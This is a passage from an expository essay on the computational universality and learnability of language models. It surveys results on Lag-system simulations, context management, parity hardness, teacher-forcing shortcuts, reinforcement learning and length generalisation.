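Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, reduced this to the order of s² tokens, regardless of the number of layers. For the same circuit, that is 196 times some constant. They spread the gates' outputs over the text so that no two pairs of gates are the same distance apart. For example, four gates could go at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7, where the six distances are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Each connection in the circuit then has its own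 weight, and the output is 0 at the steps in between.

A single reused threshold gate can therefore simulate any polynomial-time Turing machine on inputs of a given length, and an efficient algorithm can learn the gate's weights from complete texts. This removes the main objection to Malach's separate predictors. But the gate can have as many weights as the whole circuit, and it still needs different weights for each input length, unlike the Turing machine predictors of Joshi and colleagues. Magen and colleagues add that learning such gates from answers alone is infeasible if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist.

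They also tried the idea on image recognition. They trained an ordinary network to sort small photographs into ten categories, which it did with 72.15 percent accuracy. Then they recorded the output of each of its units on 4,000 images and trained a single reused unit, with ReLU in place of the threshold, to continue these records. The reused unit reached 72.11 percent accuracy and agreed with the original network on more than 99 percent of test images. The records showed every intermediate value, so the reused unit did not have to learn how to recognise images, which the original network had already learned from 45,000 labelled images.

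### General intelligence, given the appropriate data

Malach relates the theorem to the dispute over whether language models are close to general intelligence or just sophisticated autocomplete. He argues that if some computer program can achieve general intelligence, then training simple next-token predictors could in theory achieve it too, "given the appropriate data". He calls this claim somewhat theoretical because the data might need to include very long sequences of intermediate computations.

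The conditional claim is sound, and it is a good answer to the objection that such a simple training objective must produce a limited machine. However, the appropriate data would be a record of each step the intelligent program takes on a great many inputs, and anyone who could produce that record would already have the program.

Human writing is the closest thing we have to training data with worked steps, but it records only some of the steps by which people reach their conclusions. A published proof, for instance, usually leaves out the failed attempts and the reasons for trying one idea before another. Malach's theorem gives no guarantee for a learner that has to work out the missing steps itself.

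## Whether an actual language model is a universal computer

The results on learning concern predictors trained on records of a computation. The computer scientist Dale Schuurmans instead asked whether already released language models are Turing-complete with no change to their weights. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), he connected such a model to an external memory and used prompts to make it simulate a universal Turing machine. An ordinary program passed data between the model and the memory, using regular expressions (patterns that pick out pieces of text) to interpret the model's output.

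Some of the computing therefore happened outside the model. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, call this a weakness of the earlier result and do without the interpreting program. Outside the model, they keep only a string of symbols and a very simple procedure that takes symbols from the front and adds new ones at the back.

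### Lag systems

A string that changes in this way is a Lag system, a model of computation that Hao Wang introduced in 1963. At each step, the system reads the first few symbols of the string, finds the rule for that combination in a finite list, appends the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol.

Suppose the string is "a b c d E f", where the uppercase letter marks a position, and the system reads two symbols at a time. If both are lowercase, it appends the first unchanged. If the second is uppercase, it appends the first in uppercase. If the first is uppercase, it appends that letter in lowercase.

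| Step | Reads | Appends | String after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b | a | b c d E f a |
| 2 | b c | b | c d E f a b |
| 3 | c d | c | d E f a b c |
| 4 | d E | D | E f a b c D |
| 5 | E f | e | f a b c D e |

If we think of the string as a ring, with its end joined to its beginning, the letters are still in their old order. The mark has moved one place to the left, from e to d.

A language model can replace the rules. Its context window covers the front of the string, and an outer program appends its output to the back. As long as the whole string fits into the window, this is ordinary autoregressive generation. If the string is longer, the output no longer directly follows the tokens the model has just read, even though the model was trained to predict the token in that position. Schuurmans and colleagues admit that this may seem peculiar. Conversely, a deterministic model with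 a fixed window, run in this way, is a Lag system with one rule for each possible sequence of tokens in the window.

The simulation stores a Turing machine's tape in the ring and marks the square under the head with the machine's current state. The head moves left much as the mark does in the example, which takes 2n steps in a string of n symbols.

Moving the head right is much harder than moving it left. A rule rewrites each symbol based on that symbol and its right neighbour, so a mark can only pass to the left. To get one square to the right, it must go almost all the way round the ring and stop. A rule can detect that the mark has arrived next to its starting square, but a signal to stop it would also have to travel round the ring, and by then the mark would have moved on. Schuurmans and colleagues solve this with two marks that work like the hands of a clock. The fast one keeps circling,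 and the slow one moves one square for every full circle of the fast one, so it stays in place long enough for the signal to reach it. A move to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n steps. In a string of 100 symbols, the head takes 200 steps to move left and 980,400 to move right.

So far, every step deletes one symbol and appends one, so the string keeps its length. If the head reaches the end of the tape, a special rule appends two symbols (a blank square and a new end marker), which lets the tape grow without limit.

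### Testing the models on every rule

The construction turns the universal machine with 15 states and two symbols into a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Only 16 of the rules append two symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a prompt containing all the rules, followed by the two symbols to look up. Each symbol was a pair of tokens, so the model had to answer with two or four tokens and then stop. They tested all 2,027 combinations, and with the final version of the prompt the model gave the right output for every one.

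They set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable token, and fixed all random seeds. The proof consists of this check and a short argument by induction. If the string is correct before a step and the model applies the right rule, the string is also correct after it. The proof doesn't require running a long program, because every step uses one of the same 2,027 rules.

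This is better evidence than a benchmark score because the check covers every case that can come up. But it depends on the model always returning the same output for the same prompt, and a long computation would use some of the rules millions of times. If the model chose tokens at random, one wrong token could corrupt the string.

Lewandowski and colleagues later repeated the test with a smaller Lag system of 1,857 rules over 249 symbols, where 14 of the rules append two symbols. They first used another release of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but outsiders cannot check that result because the release is no longer available. They therefore used Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, whose weights Meta has published. An automated search found the prompt by trial and error, revising each version based on the rules the model had got wrong. With the final prompt, a temperature of zero and fixed seeds, the model applied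 all 1,857 rules correctly.

In these tests, the model only has to find a pair of symbols in a list of about 2,000 entries and copy the output next to it. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a 4-gram model, which chooses each token by looking up the previous three in a table, can do the same task. It is therefore universal too, even though nobody would expect it to hold a conversation.

### Models with random weights

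To check whether Llama 4's universality comes from its training, Lewandowski and colleagues ran the test on untrained networks, with weights set at random and then frozen.

Such a network can't follow rules written in a prompt, so they left the prompt out and trained two other networks around it, keeping the original frozen. An encoder turns each symbol of the Lag system into a list of numbers that the frozen network takes as input, and a decoder turns its output back into a symbol. They tested whether any encoder and decoder could make the random network give the correct output for every pair of symbols.

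The experiments used an attention network, a recurrent network and a network that updates a small internal model as it reads, each with 30 random starting points. With 64 numbers per symbol, every run produced a code under which the frozen network applied all 1,857 rules. This took as few as 1,000 rounds of training and never more than 20,000.

The encoder handles one symbol at a time, so the frozen network has to combine the two symbols itself. But the code has a 64-number entry for each of the 249 symbols and for the stop marker, and training tunes all 16,000 numbers to satisfy 1,857 rules. Much of the rule table therefore ends up in the code, and the random network only has to mix its inputs in a way that a suitable code can use.

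### Programmability

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training doesn't add computational power. In their view it adds *programmability*, which is how easily a user can find a prompt that produces the behaviour they want. Programming an untrained network requires searching for a special code, whereas a trained model accepts instructions in English. They see further training on instructions as a way to spare users the work of designing prompts. They describe models trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step as searching for better prompts themselves.

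Lewandowski and colleagues also use universality to answer sceptics. Given the right prompt, a universal computer can produce any computable behaviour. So when a language model fails at planning or logic, they attribute the failure to the prompt rather than to an inherent computational limit. They accept that computational complexity restricts what anyone can get a model to do in practice.

But to make Llama 4 plan a delivery route with the kind of prompt that the proof guarantees, a user would have to write a route-planning program, translate it into the input format of the 15-state machine and put the result in the string. An outer program would then show the model two symbols at a time, together with the 1,857 rules. All the planning would be in the user's program, just as a new laptop is a universal computer but can't play chess until someone installs a chess program. People who say that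 language models can't plan mean that the models fail when they get the problem in words, and the proof has no bearing on that.

The result on random networks also implies that universality cannot explain what a trained model can do. Llama 4 can answer questions about history and write working code, while a random network can do neither, even though both are universal. The explanation must be something the model acquired in training. This could be called programmability, but the word would then cover almost everything people mean by a language model's abilities, including its knowledge.

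Llama 4 still passes the tests after being trained on next-token prediction, so that training does not necessarily make a network computationally limited. But if networks are universal before they have seen any text, their universality is not evidence that next-token prediction is a good way to train them.

### One model or a family of models

*The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) argues that most proofs of Turing completeness are about families of models, not the fixed systems that people use. These proofs use a longer context window or more digits of precision for longer inputs. A deployed language model is a fixed system, which the paper defines as a transformer whose weights, precision and context window never change, together with a rule for choosing each token and a context manager.

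The same distinction holds between a Turing machine and a family of circuits, none of which is a universal computer by itself. Cui and colleagues list 14 works that claim to simulate Turing machines with transformers, or that others have read as claiming this, and classify all of them as letting the window grow with the input or the computation. Only two keep the precision constant.

This criticism is fair, but it weakens some proofs more than others. A Turing machine also uses more tape for longer inputs, and a transformer that keeps its weights and gets a longer window is similar to a machine with more tape. Li and Wang's construction comes close to this, since only its positional encoding changes. The comparison works less well for proofs that need more layers or more precise arithmetic as the input grows, because those changes affect the machine itself.

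The tests on Gemini and Llama use a single model with a fixed window, so the criticism does not apply to them. Cui and colleagues recognise this and take such results as evidence that much depends on the context manager.

### What the context manager contributes

A context manager that can run Python code makes the whole system Turing-complete even if the model is useless. Cui and colleagues therefore consider managers that can do little more than take tokens from the front of a string, add tokens to the end and call the model.

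One common method is to replace older parts of the context with a shorter summary, and coding assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have commands that do this. Suppose a system reads a long text by filling its window, writing a summary, and continuing with the summary and the next part of the text. Everything it retains from the earlier parts has to be in the window, and a window of fixed length has only finitely many possible contents. Cui and colleagues prove that such a system can do no more than a Turing machine with a constant amount of memory.

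This is enough for some tasks. The system can compute the parity of an input of any length, because each summary only has to include "odd" or "even". It is also enough for Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku solver.

But the system can't always detect whether the second half of a text repeats the first. If the window holds N tokens, there are more possible first halves of N + 1 tokens than possible windows. Two different first halves must therefore produce the same window, and the system behaves the same way for both from then on. For a real model, this happens only with very long texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of a million, the number of possible windows has about 4.7 million digits.

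A manager that deletes one token and appends one at each step, as in the example with the letters, keeps the string the same length, so the system's memory is proportional to the length of its input. Cui and colleagues show that such systems can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with that much memory. Comparing the two halves of a text is one such problem. A user could provide more memory by adding blanks to the input, but would have to know in advance how many the computation needs.

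Universality requires a string that can grow, and appending up to two tokens per step is enough. In the Lag system for Gemini, fewer than one rule in a hundred appends two symbols, but without those rules the system would not be universal. The model can produce the two outputs in separate calls. Cui and colleagues describe a manager that calls the model twice on the same pair of symbols, using one control token to request the first output and another to request the second. The manager deletes a symbol only after the second call.

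| Context manager | Memory | What the system can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises old context | constant | at most what a machine with finitely many states and no tape can |
| Deletes one token, appends one | proportional to the input | what a Turing machine with that much memory can |
| Deletes one token, appends one or two | unlimited | everything a Turing machine can |
| Reads and writes an external memory | unlimited | everything a Turing machine can |

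The same transformer can therefore belong to a very weak system or to a universal one. Cui and colleagues conclude that context management affects a system's computational power more than the transformer does. They also show that a one-layer transformer can do its part of the computation, because with suitable weights it can implement any table that assigns one token to each pair of tokens.

Still, the context manager isn't universal by itself either. A string that only gains and loses symbols computes nothing without rules, like a tape without a machine to read it. It makes sense to call Llama 4 and its outer program together a universal computer. Schuurmans and colleagues call the language model "unaided", which overstates what it does alone, because all of the growing memory is outside it.

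### A single transformer with unlimited context

Another option is to drop the context manager and let the transformer read everything. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) study a transformer with fixed weights that can take an input of any length and write a chain of thought of any length. They prove three negative results about whether it can match a given Turing machine, which means giving the same final answer on every input on which the machine halts.

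A transformer that computes with a fixed number of digits cannot match a machine that does ordinary arithmetic. The sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different answers, but when a sum is long enough, the transformer cannot count the ones correctly. This is because rounding makes its encoding of positions repeat and its attention weights too small to represent. With four decimal places, for example, an equal share of attention among 30,000 tokens rounds to zero.

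The other two results allow unlimited precision. They rest on a bound for how much a single token can matter. In a transformer with L layers, changing one token of an n-token input, other than the last, changes the output scores by at most

C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C depends on the transformer but not on the input. With three layers, this is about 0.048 × C for a thousand tokens and 0.00019 × C for a million. The reason is the dilution that softmax attention causes on long inputs, which is unavoidable if the attention scores can't exceed a fixed limit.

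Qiao and colleagues then require the transformer to always score its chosen token above every other token by at least a fixed margin. They prove that no transformer can do this and also match a machine whose answer often depends on a few symbols of the input.

For example, writing out more steps does not help a transformer find the parity of a long string of 0s and 1s, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Two strings that differ in one digit have different parities, so their chains of thought must end in different answers and therefore differ at some first token. Before that token, the transformer has read two texts that are the same except for one digit. If the strings are long enough, that digit changes the scores too little for the transformer to choose one token confidently in the first case and a different one in the second.

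A transformer that always takes the highest-scoring token could still be right when that token leads by only a tiny margin. For such transformers, Qiao and colleagues prove that training has zero probability of producing one that matches the machine on all inputs. The theorem assumes that training is partly random and spreads the final weights over a continuous range, and that each input has few acceptable chains of thought. For parity, the number of acceptable chains has to grow more slowly than roughly the square root of the number of digits. Under these assumptions, the weights that give correct results on longer and longer inputs lie in thinner and thinner slices of the range, whose total size shrinks to zero.

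These theorems are about inputs of unlimited length and have little bearing on the lengths people use. For a transformer with 32 layers, the formula above gives a value below C only when n exceeds about 10⁶⁸. A transformer could also have zero probability of being right on every possible input and still be right on all inputs of up to a billion tokens. The theorem about training treats weights as real numbers with infinitely many digits. Qiao and colleagues note that it does not carry over to finite precision, where the weights have only finitely many settings and any setting that works could have a positive probability. Their first theorem does cover finite precision, at least for tasks like arithmetic.

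Jiang and colleagues' proof that softmax transformers are Turing-complete is compatible with these results because it relies on different assumptions. Their transformer multiplies its attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, so the scores have no fixed limit and the bound on the influence of a single token does not apply. Their proof also uses weights chosen by hand, which the theorem about training doesn't rule out, and it does not keep the precision fixed. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer of the type they study, with unlimited precision, could be Turing-complete if it did not have to be confident or produced by training.

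### A model with memory and tools

Qiao and colleagues also have a positive result. They define an agent as a system in which transformers repeatedly work on an external memory using a few simple tools, and they prove that for every Turing machine some agent gives the same answers. The transformers have a fixed size and compute with a fixed number of digits.

The earlier machine that turns a three-digit binary number x into 8 − x can illustrate how this works. After one step on the input 110, the tape holds 010 and the machine is in the state "flip" on the second square. The agent's memory writes the state in front of the scanned symbol:

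0 [flip] 1 0

A tool finds the state and passes the part around it, "0 [flip] 1", to a transformer. The machine's rule is to write 0, move right and stay in "flip", so the transformer returns "0 0 [flip]". Another tool puts this in place of the old part, and the memory becomes:

0 0 [flip] 0

The agent repeats this until the machine halts. The transformer only ever reads a short piece of text, so the length of the tape does not affect it. Each step of the machine takes one cycle, whereas a single move to the right in the Lag system can take almost a million steps.

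The tools run in linear time and are the same for every Turing machine. Tools that meet these conditions could still do all the computation, since a program can carry out one step of a universal machine in linear time. But the tools in the proof only find, replace and delete symbols and check whether to stop, so the transformer has to apply the machine's rules. The result agrees with Schuurmans's 2023 work and with the last row of the table above.

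### The comparison with physical computers

Defenders of universality can reply that no physical computer has unlimited memory either. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 128 billion bits, so it has finitely many states and can't compare the halves of a long enough text using that memory alone. People still call it a universal computer. Lewandowski and colleagues call modern computers universal because we can program them to do any computable task that their resources allow.

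This is a good reply, but it does not apply to every way of using a language model. We call a laptop universal because it can do larger computations with more storage and the same processor. The same is true of a language model with external memory, as in a Lag system or an agent, because the string can grow while the model stays the same. It is not true of a model whose only memory is its context window, because the window has a maximum length, and extending it usually means training the model further.

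Finite computers also differ enormously in how much they can do. If a model writes one token for each step of a computation, a window of a million tokens fits at most a million steps. A processor that runs a billion steps per second completes a million in a millisecond. The window is also a small memory, since a million tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 hold about two megabytes of information.

An external memory removes the limit on the number of steps, but the computation is still slow because every step requires a call to the model. At ten calls per second, an agent would take more than a day to do what the processor does in that millisecond. In the Lag system, moving the head one square to the right in a string of 100 symbols would take about 27 hours.

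Nobody would use a language model in this way. One token can accomplish much more than one step of a Turing machine, for instance when a model recalls a fact or names the theorem that solves a problem. When a task requires a long, exact calculation, the model can write a short program and have an ordinary processor run it. The model must still write the right program, and its own universality does not help with that.

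## Whether training finds a procedure when the steps are not supplied

Malach's theorem guarantees learning when the training texts show every step of a computation. Most texts show much less, and many give only a question and its answer. Weights that carry out the procedure may still exist, but training has to find them, and for some simple functions finding them provably takes far too long.

### A function that is easy to compute and hard to find

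The standard example is again parity with hidden digits, where the learner does not know which digits count toward the parity. With 30 digits there are 2³⁰ possible rules, or about a billion, and a network with one hidden layer can compute any of them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained such a network with several times as many hidden units as it needed. It did worse as the number of digits grew, and at around 30 digits it never did better than guessing. Wies and colleagues got the same result with a transformer on 32 digits.

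A nearly correct rule does no better than guessing here. Suppose the answer depends on ten digits and the learner has found nine of them. Its prediction is wrong exactly when the missing digit is 1, which happens on half of all inputs. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, and in this case it has almost no information about which steps bring the learner closer to the correct rule.

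Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this precise by measuring how much the gradient depends on the hidden rule. At any given setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient across all rules for d digits is at most

G² / 2ᵈ

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. With 100 digits, the denominator is about 10³⁰, so the gradient is practically the same whichever rule is correct. The bound holds for every architecture, which means that a deeper or wider network would not solve the problem.

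This is an average over all rules, so one particular parity could still be easy. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, rule this out for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If training starts from random weights and adds a little random noise at each step, the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of digits the parity depends on, whichever digits they are. Their proof uses a simpler loss than the one used to train language models, but the result agrees with what people see in practice.

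The difficulty comes from gradient descent, not a lack of data, since solving linear equations modulo 2 needs only a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of digits.

Intermediate answers make a large difference even outside text. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to decide whether an odd number of lines sloped downwards, given several images with one sloping line each. With more images, a network trained only on the final answer made no progress in 20,000 training steps. Networks also trained on the slope of each line needed only 2,500 steps to do well.

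### Functions that no efficient learner can learn

For some functions, changing the learning method would not help either, provided that one-way functions exist, as Magen and colleagues also assume. Cryptographers can turn any one-way function into a *pseudorandom function*, which anyone with its secret key can compute quickly. Without the key, no polynomial-time procedure can distinguish the function's outputs from coin flips.

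Suppose each training text contains a number and one output bit of such a function. A learner that predicted the bit for new numbers noticeably better than chance would distinguish the outputs from coin flips, which no efficient procedure can do. Therefore no efficient method can learn every efficiently computable function from inputs and answers alone.

This does not contradict Malach's theorem, because worked steps can reveal the key. If the computation begins by XORing each digit of the number with a digit of the key, a text that shows the result reveals the whole key to anyone who compares it with the number. Worked steps can contain information that no feasible amount of computation could extract from the answers.

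The result says little about language models in particular, since it applies equally to people and to every other kind of machine.

### Gradient descent from a specially built starting point

Parity is a different case, because an efficient method for learning it exists. Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that gradient descent can learn it too, if we can choose the starting weights. More generally, if any polynomial-time algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, a network of polynomial size can learn it almost as accurately by stochastic gradient descent. The starting weights do not depend on which function in the class is being learned.

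The construction makes the network into a computer that already contains the learning algorithm. Some of its weights serve as memory, and at each training step gradient descent only has to store information from the latest example in them. For hidden parities, the built-in algorithm could solve linear equations.

This requires training on one example at a time. Averaging the gradient over very many examples mostly cancels out the information from individual ones. Abbe and Sandon prove that when gradient descent averages over all examples and has a tiny amount of noise, it fails to learn parities of n digits in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, for all large enough n and any starting weights. For 1,000 digits, that is about 10³⁰ steps.

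Ordinary training starts from random weights, with no learning algorithm programmed into the network, and averages over batches of examples. Shoshani and Shamir call the architecture and starting point "contrived", and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to use such a network instead of the algorithm it imitates. But the theorem shows that a claim that gradient descent can't learn parity is false unless it specifies the starting weights or how the examples are averaged.

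Developers often train a language model further after it has learned from a large amount of text. Its weights are not random when this further training starts, so a hardness proof for random initial weights does not directly apply. But no one has proved that training on ordinary text produces the kind of starting point that Abbe and Sandon construct.

### When the correct earlier tokens give the answer away

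The failures so far involve a single answer, but next-token training usually has many tokens to learn from. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that these extra tokens can make learning harder. They use a simple path-finding task in which several separate paths lead from a starting point, and the model must write out the one that ends at a given goal.

Suppose the paths are 5→2→7→1 and 5→9→4→8. The model reads the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal:

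4→8, 5→2, 7→1, 9→4, 5→9, 2→7; start 5, goal 8

The correct answer is 5, 9, 4, 8. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each number from the correct earlier ones. Given 9, it only has to find the connection that starts with 9 and copy the 4, and it finds the 8 in the same way. Only the choice of 9 requires planning, because two connections start with 5. An easy way to choose is to work backwards from the goal, from 8 to 4 to 9.

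Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 such problems, including a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The models fit the training problems perfectly, but on new problems of the same size they did no better than choosing a path at random. With five paths, they were right about a fifth of the time. When given a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, even if it didn't lead to the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer.

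Once a model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more from the later tokens. It can still learn from whether its first choice was right, but making that choice correctly requires combining several backward lookups. If any lookup is wrong, the choice is no better than a guess, much as with a parity rule that misses one digit. With ten candidate operations for each of five lookups, there are 100,000 combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, learning from the first choice alone takes exponential time in the number of lookups. They also argue that more data would not help, because the shortcut works on every training text.

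They tried two remedies. The first was to have the model write the path backwards, as 8, 4, 9, 5, so that it could find every token by a lookup. Even models trained from scratch then learned the task. The second was to replace the answer in the model's input with meaningless placeholders, so that the model had to predict every number from the connections alone. For most graphs, the models could not even fit the training data this way, but for some of the easier graphs they fit it and also solved new problems. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the second remedy did not work consistently, but counts its partial success as evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure.

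The failure is narrow, since the backward version succeeds and also uses next-token prediction with teacher forcing. A model that could first write "8 comes from 4, 4 comes from 9, 9 comes from 5" would need only lookups. The failure occurs when a text puts a choice before the things it depends on. For this reason, Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that their result is compatible with Malach's.

Ordinary text often has this order. A novelist may plan the ending before writing the opening, but readers and language models get the opening first. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that models trained on novels would generate conflicts at random and then force a resolution, though they admit this is hard to test.

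### Getting the steps from the model itself

If the training texts leave out the steps, the model may be able to supply them through reinforcement learning. It writes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them (usually by checking the final answer), and further training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples of models trained this way. In its simplest form, this method is next-token training on the model's own successful attempts, so the result is still a next-token predictor.

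Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, analyse why this works so well. Their main task is again parity, now over all the digits. Most of their training texts contain only the digits and the answer, but a fraction p also include a tally of the parity after each digit.

Next-token training teaches the model to imitate this mixture. With probability p, it writes a tally and gets the right answer. Otherwise it answers at once, in effect guessing, and is right half the time. So if 10 percent of the training examples include a tally, the model is right 55 percent of the time when it samples tokens according to their probabilities.

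If the model always takes the most probable token instead, it writes tallies only if p is more than a third. Every tally begins with the first digit of the input, and so do half of the immediate answers. So after writing that digit, the model continues with a tally if p is greater than (1 − p)/2, and stops otherwise.

Reinforcement learning changes the mixture. Keeping only the correct attempts keeps all the tallies but only half of the guesses, so the new fraction of tallies is

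p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

The fraction of texts with a tally rises from 10 percent to 18, 31 and 47 percent over three rounds. It is then above a third, so a model that takes the most probable token writes a tally every time. The ratio of tallies to guesses doubles in each round, so 19 rounds would be enough to pass a third even if only one text in a million had a tally at the start.

In an experiment with 50 digits, where a quarter of the texts included tallies, transformers that always took the most probable token still did no better than chance after almost 13 million texts. Reinforcement learning then brought them to 100 percent accuracy after very few more examples, and their answers grew from one token to 50. Reinforcement learning usually worked even when the reward depended only on the final answer, but it could fail if it started too early.

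The proof covers a chain of linear predictors similar to Malach's, with a reward that checks the whole tally, not just the answer. It guarantees that the entire process takes polynomial time as long as worked examples are not exponentially rare. If p is the share of worked examples in the training data, the number of reinforcement learning rounds grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p. The time for the next-token training beforehand grows polynomially with 1/p, because the model needs enough tallies to learn how to write them.

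This mechanism makes existing steps more common but can't create them, because doubling p has no effect if p is 0. A model that had never seen a tally and wrote 50 random digits would get them all right with probability 1 in 2⁵⁰. Rewarding only the final answer wouldn't help much, because half of all random tallies end in the right digit. Tsilivis and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained models to multiply seven-digit numbers, using texts of which 10 percent included the steps. The models did not learn the steps in any of three runs, so reinforcement learning had no steps to reinforce.

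Tsilivis and colleagues' results with pretrained models are harder to interpret. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school mathematics problems, with written steps in only 5 percent of the examples. With reinforcement learning, it quickly matched a model that had seen steps in every example, then surpassed it. By the end, its solutions looked different from those in the examples. The researchers think it was probably drawing on its original training text, but the experiment cannot show whether it found new steps or recalled old ones.

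*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) proposes applying this to ordinary text. The model writes some reasoning before predicting each token and gets a reward if its prediction matches the text. In a published proof, for instance, the model could try to reconstruct the reasoning the author left out, and the next line would serve as the answer to check against. This is a sensible response to the lack of worked steps, but a lucky guess earns the same reward as good reasoning, and writing a chain of thought for every predicted token takes a lot of computation.

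### Inputs longer than those in training

Even a model that answers every test question correctly may have learned something that works only at the lengths it was trained on. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which models trained to add 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, whether they had 50 million weights or 3 billion. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones, but beyond a certain point more training data hardly helped.

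How the steps are written also matters. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2025), Hou and colleagues trained transformers on texts that imitate a Turing machine by repeatedly copying earlier text with small changes. The models could do longer additions and multiplications than any in training, and could follow randomly generated programs for longer. Because the texts supplied the steps, the result concerns how far a model can extend a procedure it has been shown.

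Huang and colleagues (2025) asked which functions a transformer can extend to longer inputs in a single forward pass. They used C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can check that brackets are balanced and at most four deep. It checks that the number of opening brackets minus closing brackets stays between 0 and 4 throughout the text and is 0 at the end. According to Yang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues proved that, for every function C-RASP can express, an idealised learner eventually gives correct answers on inputs of all lengths. The proof does not establish how long the training texts must be.

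Yang and colleagues show that no general algorithm can calculate how long the training texts must be, even for programs with only two layers of counting. Such a program can check whether the letter counts in a text solve a given equation in whole numbers. If the smallest solution is enormous, the program outputs "no" for every text of reasonable length, just like a program that always outputs "no". An algorithm that calculated the required length could therefore be used to determine whether any given equation of this kind has a solution, which mathematicians have proved no algorithm can do.

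Real transformers have limited precision, which makes the problem milder. Yang and colleagues prove that for fixed-precision transformers, texts of length exponential in the size of the program are enough, and that the worst cases need texts this long. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces the length to polynomial by measuring texts after abbreviating their repetitions. The number of examples can still be exponential in the size of the smallest program for the task.

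These results describe the worst case, and simple tasks need much less. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, show how the length and the number of training texts trade off. They calculate a critical length C such that any two fixed-precision transformers of given sizes that agree on all texts up to length C agree on every text. If the learner sees N random texts of up to K letters, their bound on its error rate for longer texts is proportional to

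1 / (N × a)

For an alphabet of two letters, a is the probability of getting at least C heads in K coin flips. If C is 10, then a is about 0.001 for K = 10 and 0.59 for K = 20, so doubling the length of the texts here improves the bound as much as using 600 times as many texts. Increasing K to 30 raises a only to 0.98, so beyond that point more texts help more than longer ones. Experiments with small transformers showed the same pattern.

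For a model with realistic precision and vocabulary, C would be astronomically large, so the bound guarantees nothing about actual language models. Henry and colleagues also assume a learner that tries random weights until it finds some that fit the training texts, which is very different from gradient descent. Their transformers, which have no positional encodings, can compute only the functions computable by a machine that has no tape and never returns to a state it has left. This excludes parity, because the parity machine keeps switching between "even" and "odd".

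### Training on the output of random programs

Another approach is to expose a network to as many procedures as possible. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran random programs on a universal machine and trained networks to predict the next symbol of the output. The networks never saw the programs or their intermediate steps.

The best possible predictor for such data is Solomonoff induction. It considers every program that could have produced the symbols so far, and gives a program of N bits a weight of 2⁻ᴺ. If a program of N bits produced the data, the method makes fewer than N mistakes before it predicts everything correctly. No computer can carry it out exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and some never finish. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore limit how long the programs are and how long they run, and prove that the training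 data approach the ideal as these limits and the number of samples grow.

They report that larger models predicted better and that large transformers trained on this data also did well on other tasks. This suggests that a network can learn some general prediction strategies from outputs alone. But their largest transformer had only six layers. The theory also assumes that the network can learn whatever the data require, which is the point in question.

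There are also reasons to expect limits. A specific 100-bit program turns up with a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, so the training data consist mostly of the output of much simpler programs. Also, if one-way functions exist, some short programs produce pseudorandom output that no efficient predictor can continue without the key.

For data from simpler random sources, where each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones, the best predictor is known and practical. The largest transformer matched it on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, transformers did not keep up this performance, while LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, did.

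### Learnable, hard and undecided

The clearest results concern a few simple tasks, and most of them depend on what the training texts contain.

| Task | Training | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of hidden digits | Texts with all the steps | Learnable | Proof and experiments |
| Parity of hidden digits | Answers only | Exponentially slow for standard gradient descent | Proofs for particular settings, and experiments |
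| Parity of all digits | Steps in a small share of texts, then reinforcement learning | Learnable | Proof for linear predictors, experiments with transformers |
| Pseudorandom functions | Answers only | Impossible for any efficient learner | Proof, if one-way functions exist |
| Path-finding | Path written from the start | Models only guess | Experiments |
| Path-finding | Path written from the goal | Learnable | Experiments |

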